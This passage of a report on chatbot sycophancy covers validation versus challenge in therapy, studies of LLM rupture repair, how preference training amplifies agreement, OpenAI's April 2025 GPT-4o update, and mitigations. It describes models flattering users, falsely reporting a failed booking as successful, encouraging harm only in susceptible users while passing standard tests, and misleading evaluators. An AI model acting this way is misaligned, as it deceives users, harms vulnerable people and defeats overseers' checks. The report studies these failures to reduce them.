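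The method is also limited for the harmful patterns in this report because it works only if the person already has some doubt. The woman with the curt text messages may well wish she could stop checking, and a helper could draw that out. Someone who is certain that his chatbot is sentient might have no misgivings to voice, so a helper would have to introduce the opposing view.

### A treatment built on validation

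If confrontation provokes resistance, a therapist might try avoiding challenge altogether. Linehan and colleagues (2002) came close to testing this in *Dialectical behavior therapy versus comprehensive validation therapy plus 12-step*. They randomly assigned 23 heroin-dependent women with borderline personality disorder to one of two year-long treatments. Dialectical behaviour therapy combines acceptance with work on changing behaviour. Comprehensive validation therapy used the same acceptance strategies, along with 12-step meetings such as Narcotics Anonymous. According to Psychiatric Times, the individual sessions in comprehensive validation therapy placed no direct emphasis on changing behaviour. All the women also received a substitute opioid.

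Both groups used less heroin than before. The women in dialectical behaviour therapy kept their use down for the full year, while opiate use in the validation group rose significantly over the last four months. Four months after treatment ended, the groups had similar results again, with opiates in 27% of urine tests after dialectical behaviour therapy and 33% after validation. Psychological symptoms improved in both groups.

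All 12 women in the validation group stayed for the year, compared with 64% of those in dialectical behaviour therapy. Behavioral Tech (2023), a training organisation for the therapy, puts the dialectical behaviour therapy group at 11 women, so about four left. A clinic that judged the treatments by how many women stayed would have preferred validation, even while opiate use in the validation group was rising.

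The women in dialectical behaviour therapy reported their drug use more accurately, although one might expect people to be more candid with a therapist who accepts them as they are. This may be because dialectical behaviour therapy also asks clients to face what they have done, but the trial was not designed to test this.

The trial had only 23 participants, so a few women could have produced most of these differences. If the women who left dialectical behaviour therapy were doing badly, their absence could also have made its later results look better. Validation in this trial was skilled clinical work, delivered alongside meetings that made their own demands, so it was very different from flattery. The trial suggests that validation keeps people in treatment and may help them substantially, but that progress may be harder to sustain without direct work on change.

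### One exchange in three versions

Suppose the woman pastes "home late" into a chatbot for the tenth evening in a row and asks whether her partner is angry. Three invented replies show how differently a chatbot could respond.

A colluding reply might read: "It makes sense that you're worried. Two words with no explanation would feel cold to anyone, and you know him best. Shall we write something light to check that he's all right?" She would probably rate this reply highly. Its first sentence acknowledges her feeling, but the rest treats the message as evidence for her worry, flatters her judgement and helps her check again.

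A cold reply might read: "Nothing in this message shows that he is angry. You have asked me this ten times. You are seeking reassurance and should stop." This may all be accurate, but it labels her and tells her to stop while she is anxious. She is likely to defend the worry by describing how he looked at breakfast, and she would then be arguing for the belief the chatbot meant to question.

The chatbot could challenge her warmly by replying, "Waiting to find out what mood someone is in can be horrible. I can't tell from two words, and I don't think another guess from me would help for long. You've asked me this most evenings. What do you make of that?" Here the chatbot acknowledges her feeling without endorsing her conclusion, admits that it doesn't know, and points out the pattern. The final question lets her say that the checking has become a problem, if she thinks it has.

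Suppose she answers, "Ok. Sorry for going on about it." A developer might count this as a success because she has stopped asking, but it could also be a withdrawal rupture. The chatbot could invite her to say more: "No need to apologise. I brought up the other evenings while you were still waiting for him, and that may have felt like a telling-off. Did it?" If she says yes, it could offer to leave the subject for tonight, or to help her plan the hour before he gets home.

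Here the chatbot takes responsibility for the timing of its observation without withdrawing it. If it had written "You're right, his message does sound a bit off", it would have removed the strain by colluding with her.

The comparison with therapy is imperfect because the man who fears his manager came to therapy to change and agreed to a goal, whereas the woman only asked a question. She and the chatbot have no agreed goal to return to after a rupture, so the chatbot would first have to ask whether she wants help with the checking. It would also need to remember the other nine evenings, which not every product does.

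### Testing language models on ruptures

In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can recognise a rupture and respond well. They wrote 21 conversations between a user and a mental health chatbot, each about five turns long with at least one rupture from the rating system. Given definitions of the ruptures, ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 labelled each conversation, picked one of ten repair strategies and wrote the chatbot's next reply. Then 22 mental health professionals and trainees each read seven of the conversations, labelled the ruptures, described what they would do and rated the models' replies.

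All three models chose the right one of six broad categories every time. For the 14 specific types, they matched the answer key in 90% to 100% of conversations. The experts matched it in 73% of cases for the broad categories and 56% for the specific types.

The task mostly tested whether a model could apply the rating manual, because the researchers adapted the conversations from the manual and gave the models its definitions. The result therefore does not mean that models understand ruptures better than clinicians do. Experts who knew the concepts well did better than those who didn't. In one conversation, all seven experts identified a minimal response where the answer key listed defensiveness, which casts some doubt on the key. Experts also pointed out that a short answer may be normal for a particular client. Because every conversation contained a rupture, the test could not measure how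 often a model would report one where there was none.

The experts gave the models' replies an average of 2.99 out of 5 for effectiveness. Claude averaged 3.14, Gemini 2.95 and ChatGPT 2.88, with no reliable overall difference between them. Nobody rated replies written by the experts, so the study does not show how much better a therapist would have done. The experts also knew that AI had written the replies, and only five of the 22 viewed AI in counselling positively.

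In their comments, several thought the replies made a reasonable first move and did not make the rupture worse. The most common complaint was that the models went too quickly from acknowledging the problem to solving it. Others said the replies assumed feelings the user had not expressed. Gemini's most common strategy, used in 11 of the 21 conversations, was to change the task or goal, which can end the tension before anyone has found out what caused it.

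The study's format may explain some of this haste. Each model had only one reply to do what a therapist might spread over several turns. It could also name only one strategy, while the researchers counted every strategy the experts mentioned.

The experts disagreed about sycophancy. One thought it helped because the user needed validation at that moment. Another said it "doesn't challenge thinking", and a third said challenge should come later in the conversation. One expert suggested telling a reluctant client that it was fine to stop for today, but that they should return to the subject another day.

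*Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (Chai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes ALLY, a simulation in which language models play both the client and the counsellor, and repairs can take several turns. The client has a hidden alliance state, which changes when the counsellor does something that this client finds hurtful. The counsellor sees only the conversation. When it detects a minor rupture, it checks in briefly. For a major one, it pauses the therapy plan, names the shift, explores what felt difficult, acknowledges its own contribution and renegotiates the task.

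One simulated client, Marcus, likes films but fears that staff will ask him to leave the cinema because he is alone. When the counsellor pressed him for exact thoughts and bodily sensations, he withdrew and said, "It's probably nothing." The counsellor remarked that his answers had got shorter and asked how that part of the conversation had been for him. Marcus said he had felt pushed for details after saying that the scene was hard to picture. The counsellor admitted that it had kept asking, and Marcus asked to be allowed to be unsure. The counsellor continued the exercise but accepted a rough description of the fear.

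In 228 sessions run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the counsellor detected 57 of 59 major ruptures and 95 of 117 minor ones within two turns, with very few false alarms. In a comparison using 100 client profiles, removing the repair process lowered an AI judge's rating of the counselling from 4.84 to 4.22 on a scale from 0 to 6. Keeping repair but stopping the counsellor from revising its plan afterwards lowered the rating only to 4.66.

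After repairs, clients set 75 limits on how the counsellor should do something and 17 on what it should do. The counsellor completed its plan in 98% of sessions. These results seem to support the lesson from the drinking trial, that people object more to how they are challenged than to being challenged, but the researchers built that assumption into the simulation. They gave each client triggers that hurt when the counsellor handles them one way and feel safe when it handles them another way.

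In ALLY, a counsellor gets credit for repair only if it responds to the strain between itself and the client. Being warm, slowing down or empathising with the client's problem is not enough. Clinical theory supports this rule, but the simulation cannot confirm it.

Twenty licensed therapists rated a sample of 20 episodes from these sessions. On five-point scales, they gave the ruptures an average of 3.72 for realism and the counsellor's repair responses an average of 3.54. Chai and colleagues warn that their detection rates would not apply to real counselling, because simulated clients tend to show strain more clearly than people do. A real user who feels told off can also close the chat, leaving no further message from which the model could detect the problem.

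## How approval and engagement signals train models to agree

A user who feels told off may press the thumbs-down button or not come back the next day. A company can record both. If it uses those records to train its model or to choose which version to release, a chatbot that says unwelcome things is at a disadvantage.

Critics of AI companies often combine the claims that ratings reward agreement, that companies optimise for continued use, and that this optimisation harms users over time. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a company could train on biased ratings without optimising for continued use, and frequent use could be harmless.

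### How training enlarges a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a model agree more. They start with a base model, which gives each possible reply y to a prompt x a probability π_base(y|x). Training then pushes the model towards replies with a high score r(x,y) from the preference model, while penalising it for moving far from the base model. In the idealised case, the best trade-off is

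π_β(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × e^(βr(x,y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the base model tilted towards high-scoring replies. The size of the tilt depends on β, the optimisation pressure. At β = 0 nothing changes, and as β rises, high-scoring replies take a growing share.

Now let A equal 1 if a reply agrees with the user's mistaken view and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that as β rises, average agreement changes at the rate

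d(average A)/dβ = Cov(A, r),

where Cov is the covariance of agreement and score across the replies the model gives at that level of β. It is positive if agreeing replies tend to score above the model's average, and negative if they tend to score below it.

Suppose there are only two replies to the woman with the curt text messages. One agrees that her partner's message is a sign of anger, and the other asks what else could explain it. The base model gives the agreeing reply 20% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer that reply. By the standard formula for preference models, a 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.405. Because e^0.405 is 1.5, each unit of β multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by 1.5. The covariance is p(1 − p) times the score gap, where p is the current chance of agreement.

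| Optimisation pressure (β) | Chance of the agreeing reply | Rate of increase per unit of β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 6.5 points |
| 2 | 36% | 9.3 points |
| 4 | 56% | 10.0 points |
| 8 | 86% | 4.7 points |

Four in ten raters preferred the lower-scoring reply, yet at β = 8 the model gives it only about one time in seven. Training on preferences moves the model further towards the higher-scoring reply as the pressure increases, rather than reproducing the raters' split. The values of β are only illustrative, because their meaning depends on the scale of the scores and the developer's settings.

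The same procedure can reduce sycophancy. If 60% of raters preferred the questioning reply, the share of agreeing replies would fall from 20% to about 1% at β = 8. When a base model almost never agrees with a particular mistake, training increases agreement slowly at first because there are few agreeing replies to promote.

With more than two possible replies, the effect of training on agreement can reverse as the pressure increases. Suppose a correction always scores 1, while agreeing replies usually score 0 but one in ten is so charming that it scores 3. Agreeing replies then average only 0.3. If the base model agrees half the time, light pressure (β = 0.5) lowers agreement to 45%, but stronger pressure (β = 2) raises it to 85%, because the model now mostly gives the charming replies. A developer who tested the model only after light training could wrongly expect heavier training to reduce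 agreement further.

### How strongly raters prefer agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how common these score gaps are, using factual quiz questions to which they had added a user's wrong guess or an objection to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 correcting ones, then scored them with publicly available preference models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and correcting replies scored higher on the rest.

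The researchers then generated several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies made the selected reply sycophantic more often when the scores favoured agreement, and less often when they favoured correction. This supports the predicted mechanism, but only for questions with a known answer that a rater can look up, such as the name of a capital city, and not for questions such as whether someone's partner is angry.

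In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked for the bias in the human choices themselves. They had a language model grade the replies in three collections of human preferences by how far each validated the user, from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers in the role of a user, and Chatbot Arena from members of the public comparing two models. Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries and aims to capture diverse values.

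| Dataset | Preferred reply was more validating | Equally validating | Less validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more validating reply won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues rightly call the preference weak, but 59% is close to the 60% in the worked example. A weak preference in the data can still become a strong tendency in a model if developers optimise hard enough.

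Much of this preference was also legitimate. The gap was often largest when the user was right, and a rater who prefers confirmation of a correct statement isn't rewarding flattery. A model might still learn that agreement scores well in general.

The datasets differed most when a user made an invalid claim about morality or a relationship. In these cases, the preferred reply in Chatbot Arena was more validating than the rejected reply more often than it was less validating, by 23.4 percentage points. The gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly favoured the less validating reply.

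A conjecture by Shapira and colleagues might explain part of this. They suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person is likely to share the prompt's mistakes. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions. The three projects also used different instructions, models and topics, so comparing them doesn't test the conjecture. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up data from ordinary users should be among the most biased, because those users always rate replies to their own prompts.

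These results support the claim that some human ratings reward unwarranted agreement in some situations. Most specialists in the survey by Ye and colleagues accepted a broader claim, that preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any model on the three datasets to see how much unwarranted agreement it would learn from them.

### Automated judges and user profiles

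Training can also favour agreement without human raters. Developers increasingly have a language model score replies against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that sound desirable but might lead such a judge to favour sycophancy, and chose 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus to write a rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

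They then trained some copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on these rubrics and others on opposite rubrics that played down the same values. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies, compared with 36.9% for the others. The gap was 0.3 percentage points after ten steps and was still widening at the end.

The researchers selected values likely to cause trouble, so this experiment shows that a rubric can introduce sycophancy, not that rubrics usually do. Among twenty values chosen at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. Even with the selected values, the models averaged only two points above a model trained with a neutral judge.

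Personalisation had a larger effect, and it needs no training. The team gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement, each matched to an invented user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. It rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

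Long conversations containing personal material raised the rate by about 2 points, even when they came from a different invented user. Conversations about unrelated mathematics, science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points. Jain and colleagues, however, found that unrelated conversations made some models more sycophantic, so length alone probably has no consistent effect. Putting a long conversation between the profile and the message weakened the profile's influence. The invented profiles were clear and relevant, but a commercial memory system may hold irrelevant or outdated facts, so the effect in real products could be quite different.

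### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user ratings making a commercial chatbot more sycophantic is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April 2025, and users soon complained of absurd flattery. By 27 April the company had decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

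OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. It described the model as going beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Those behaviors are much closer to reinforcing a harmful pattern than praising a bad business idea is.

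OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

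The covariance formula explains how that could happen, because the covariances of separate signals add up in proportion to their weights. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the existing signals score an agreeing reply 0.3 points below a correcting one, and the thumbs data scores it 0.5 points above. If the thumbs data has a weight of 0.4, the combined gap is −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, and training reduces agreement. At a weight of 0.8, the gap is +0.1, and training increases agreement. OpenAI has not published the real weights, but the example shows that giving a useful signal more weight can make a model sycophantic even if what users like stays the same.

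OpenAI's automated evaluations had generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like the model. Some of the company's expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style. OpenAI released it because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results were good.

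*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how engineers narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful. One, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going.

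OpenAI's accounts don't mention the figures for daily returns, although the second lists "usage patterns" among what A/B tests measure. Choosing between versions with these tests adds another round of optimisation after training. If agreeable versions bring people back more often, one of them will tend to be chosen, even if no version was rewarded for return visits during training.

The March version of ChatGPT that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version. OpenAI kept it partly because it had improved at mathematics, science and coding.

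### When only some users reward agreement

Months before the April update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed in simulation how training on thumbs-up data could go wrong. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. In each round, the latest version of the model replied to simulated users, a second language model rated the replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings.

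In one setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. It learned to do so within a few rounds. In another setting, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

A model predictably learns to please users who all reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues made just 2% of the simulated users in the temptation setting susceptible. The background descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% came across as independent and rewarded sound advice. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. This also happened when the descriptions did not say that the susceptible users were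 gullible, as long as something distinguished them from the rest.

The tilted policy helps explain this result because its formula applies separately to each prompt x, which includes whatever the model knows about the user. Training therefore increases agreement on prompts where the ratings favour it and reduces agreement where they favour honesty. A model that treated all users alike would earn less reward than one that adjusted its agreement to what each group of users rewards.

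Such a model is hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before training. Adding ordinary safety data improved the test scores but did little to change the behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, though the chatbot sometimes learned a subtler way to get a good rating. In the booking task, it stopped lying about the ticket and began to talk users out of the trip.

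The result depends on simulated users who reliably reward harmful advice, and the researchers did not test real people. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding answers. That study supports the general worry that models game feedback, but not the finding about susceptible users.

The GPT-4o update later showed that thumbs-up data from real users could help push a commercial model towards agreement. OpenAI's accounts describe a general change in behaviour and do not indicate that the model treated some users differently from others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did find such differences. Without any user profile, the 14 models they tested agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when a message suggested that the user did not want to hear disagreement, and 14% when it suggested openness.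 Their study cannot show whether training on ratings caused the difference. Whatever the cause, people who discourage disagreement get less of it, which could matter a great deal for someone dwelling on a grievance.

### Return visits and time spent

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came to do, and writes that "[o]ften, less time in the product is a sign it worked." The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and said it had changed how it used feedback and was trying to measure long-term usefulness.

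In the same post, OpenAI says it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because a return suggests that ChatGPT was useful. A spokesperson gave The New York Times the same explanation when asked about the company's aims, and OpenAI calls its goal "healthy engagement". The denial is compatible with the reporting because it concerns time spent, while the reporting mostly concerns return visits.

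For some harmful patterns, return visits are a more worrying measure than time spent. Someone who seeks reassurance for three minutes every night would add little to time spent, but would count as a daily user, just like someone who checks a recipe every night.

There is considerable evidence that return visits influence decisions at OpenAI. Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reproduces a Wall Street Journal report based partly on interviews with people who worked on GPT-4o. They said OpenAI trained the model heavily on users' choices between pairs of replies, millions of which it collected through ChatGPT each day. Early versions trained this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Daily use also rose, in what one person called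 a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

Competition later strengthened the incentive. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The Journal reported that in December Altman asked staff to make "better use of user signals". OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review and testing, and that it had adjusted its training to keep such feedback from becoming too powerful.

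The reporting describes OpenAI training models on which replies users preferred and, separately, setting targets for daily use and tracking it on dashboards. It does not establish that OpenAI rewarded a model directly for getting users to return. The two practices may encourage the same model behavior, but a company can also pursue more daily users by making its product faster or better at coding.

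OpenAI has also made decisions that a company interested only in engagement would probably have avoided. It withdrew HH within days despite the favourable A/B results. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable. After many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o every day, perhaps 100,000 people, and some objected strongly. That share probably understates how many people liked the model, because most users no longer had access to it.

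Advertising gives OpenAI a new reason to want people's attention. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would introduce adverts, it said they would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that subscriptions remained its priority, according to Fortune (2026). It also promised not to optimise for time spent. An Advisor Perspectives (2026) column argues that this promise will be hard to keep and hard for outsiders to check. It notes that Meta reported an 8% rise in user engagement and a 22% rise in advertising revenue in one quarter of 2025. Meta's figures illustrate the incentive, but they are not evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise.

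Nearly all of this evidence concerns one company. Its staff have spoken to reporters, and it published an unusually frank account of its mistake. The evidence does not show whether other developers give return visits more or less weight than this company does.

### Whether such optimisation harms users

The claim that optimising for approval or continued use harms people over time has the least direct support. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. Several families have sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting engagement before safety. Many of these cases involved GPT-4o, but they can't show how many of these people would have become ill with a model trained differently. OpenAI has said the extent of AI's causal role is still unsettled.

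Trials and chat records offer indirect support. People's first impressions of an agreeable or friendly AI poorly predict what they value a month later, and Claude users gave above-average approval even to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. A developer who trusts such ratings could therefore miss or reward harm. But ratings that miss harm do not necessarily cause it, and sycophancy had small average effects in the three-week trial.

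A direct test would be to randomly assign people to versions of a model that differ only in how much their training relied on user approval, then follow their relationships, beliefs and mental health for months. OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 partly matched this design, since some users received HH while others kept an older version. The published accounts of that test cover what people liked and how often they came back, but not their wellbeing.

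## Training models to disagree usefully and warmly

A developer could offset raters' preference for agreement by rewarding disagreement, but a chatbot that disagrees coldly may drive people away before they hear anything useful. The aim is a reply like the one to the woman with the curt text messages, which sympathised with her and still questioned her checking. One prominent study suggests that it is hard to train a model to do both.

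### Whether warmth costs accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer and tested their accuracy. They took real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies to sound like a close, supportive friend, keeping every fact the same. They then trained GPT-4o and four open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on the rewritten conversations.

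The test questions had checkable answers and covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Before the training, the models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The table shows how much warmth training raised the error rate when users added something personal to the question.

| What the user's message contained | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
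|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The increases of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract presumably describe the worst-affected conditions, since the averages are lower. The pattern is still worrying for people like the woman with the text messages, who tend to open the chatbot when they are upset and may already be mistaken.

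The researchers checked several other explanations. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics held up in every model except the smallest, so the training had not generally damaged the models. Warm replies were shorter, but the error rate was still 7 points higher after adjusting for length. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral), which was the most informative check. The cold models ranged from 3 points worse to 13 points better than the originals, and made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout. Training on rewritten conversations therefore does not in itself reduce accuracy.

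It is less clear that warmth must reduce accuracy. In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) told GPT-4o to offer "sincere reassurance and encouragement" and validate people's feelings in its rewrites. The models trained on these rewrites learned to reassure as well as to sound friendly, and a chatbot trained to reassure could easily start telling people they are right.

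The rewritten replies were supposed to contain the same facts as the originals, and a check of 50 found the rewriting satisfactory, so the models probably did not learn errors from them. More likely, the models already associated a warm manner with going along with people, and the training strengthened that association. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible sources for it. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so warmth and accommodation occur together in the text that models learn from. Human raters may also have rewarded warmth over accuracy in earlier training.

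In either case, the link comes from examples, and other examples might weaken it. Training a model on warm replies that contradict the user would be a good test, but the study did not include one. The friendly but critical replies in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that warm disagreement is possible. Developers need a training signal that makes such replies common.

### Grading replies against written principles

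One option is to have a model grade replies against a written description of how a chatbot should behave, instead of relying on what users like. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an attempt to do this for relationship advice.

The company began with a million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, and about 38,000 of those asked for personal guidance. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude would agree that the other person was at fault after hearing only one side, or help someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

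Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with 15% on average elsewhere. Anthropic gives this as one reason for the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations, but it can explain only a small part of it. If pushback adds 9 percentage points to the rate, a 6-point increase in pushback would add only about half a point. Something else about relationship conversations, perhaps that Claude hears only one side, must explain most of the difference.

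For training, Anthropic wrote synthetic relationship scenarios based on the ways users had pushed back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave.

Anthropic then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. It gave each new model the first part of a conversation and presented the earlier replies as the model's own. This made the test harder because models tend to stay consistent with their previous replies. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved on other topics.

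In one example close to the woman's situation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said that the texts were not clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. It disagreed with the user's fear while still taking the anxiety seriously.

Anthropic acknowledges that it can't say how much the new training data contributed, because many things change between one model and the next. It could find out by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training data includes the scenarios. The choice of test conversations may also exaggerate newer models' improvement. If a conversation is in the test because an older model happened to fail on it, a second attempt will often go better even without any change in training.

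The grader scored willingness to push back, maintain a position under challenge and speak frankly, so a merely stubborn model could score well. But the user's pushback is sometimes correct. If the woman replies that her partner slammed the door that morning, the chatbot should reconsider. The result also depends on the principles used for grading, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that even an appealing one, such as social harmony, could make a model more sycophantic. The halved rate describes only what Claude wrote, because nobody followed up with the users to see whether their relationships improved.

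### Judging advice by its consequences

Raters normally judge advice before anyone has acted on it, so they have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences their guess. A chatbot can therefore get a good rating by making raters too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tried to remove this incentive by showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

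Their main setting was a shop. A simulated customer needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which models have it. After the conversation, the customer decides what to buy. In ordinary training, the customer then rates the chatbot. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the customer rates it only after learning whether the television meets the requirement. The chatbot can no longer improve its rating by raising false hopes, because its claims don't change whether the television has 8K resolution.

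The researchers scored each purchase by its actual value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. With ordinary feedback, customers' satisfaction rose during training while the value of their purchases fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim falsely that televisions had 8K resolution.

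The team then tried the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who rated them from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots equally at first, so honesty barely reduced their approval. A developer who stopped measuring then would have no reason to prefer the better one.

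The effect on sycophancy was much smaller. The original model scored 0.685 on a standard test, where lower is better. It scored 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight ratings. Learning to describe televisions honestly apparently did little to stop the model from adapting its answers to users' opinions. The models were also small by current standards and several years old, and language models simulated the customers and supplied their ratings during training.

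Personal advice has no clear outcome like the one in the shop example. If the chatbot tells the woman that her partner is probably just busy, and the simulation has him come home in a good mood, the reassurance looks excellent in hindsight, although it may have made her more likely to ask again tomorrow. To measure that effect, the simulation would have to continue for weeks and predict how her habit develops, which researchers cannot yet do reliably even for real people. Hindsight also doesn't help when someone never discovers the mistake, as with the Claude users who went on believing something false.

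### Correcting the preference model

A developer could instead keep human ratings and try to remove the bias from the model that learns from them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried this with five publicly available preference models, which they call reward models.

Their method resembles the steering vectors that Kirk and colleagues used to make a chatbot friendlier, but removes something from the model's activations instead of adding it. To correct a bias towards long answers, for instance, the researchers ran pairs of long and short correct answers through the preference model. They averaged the activations for each kind and took the difference, which gave a direction p, scaled to length 1, that represents length. They then replaced each reply's activations h with

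h − α(p·h)p,

where p·h measures how far h points in that direction and α sets how much of it to remove. At α = 1, the preference model scores the reply with that component gone.

This worked fairly well for length, the order in which answers appear and expressions of uncertainty. Average accuracy on a general test of preference models stayed at about 70%. The correction for uncertainty matters for useful disagreement because challenging someone honestly often means admitting ignorance. Before the correction, the preference models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure". For the same reason, a preference model could underrate a reply telling the woman that nobody can judge a mood from two words.

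Sycophancy proved harder to correct. The researchers selected questions that each preference model answered correctly on its own, then added a suggestion from the user. Ideally, the model would always favour a right suggestion and never a wrong one.

| Preference model | Sided with a wrong user | Sided with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
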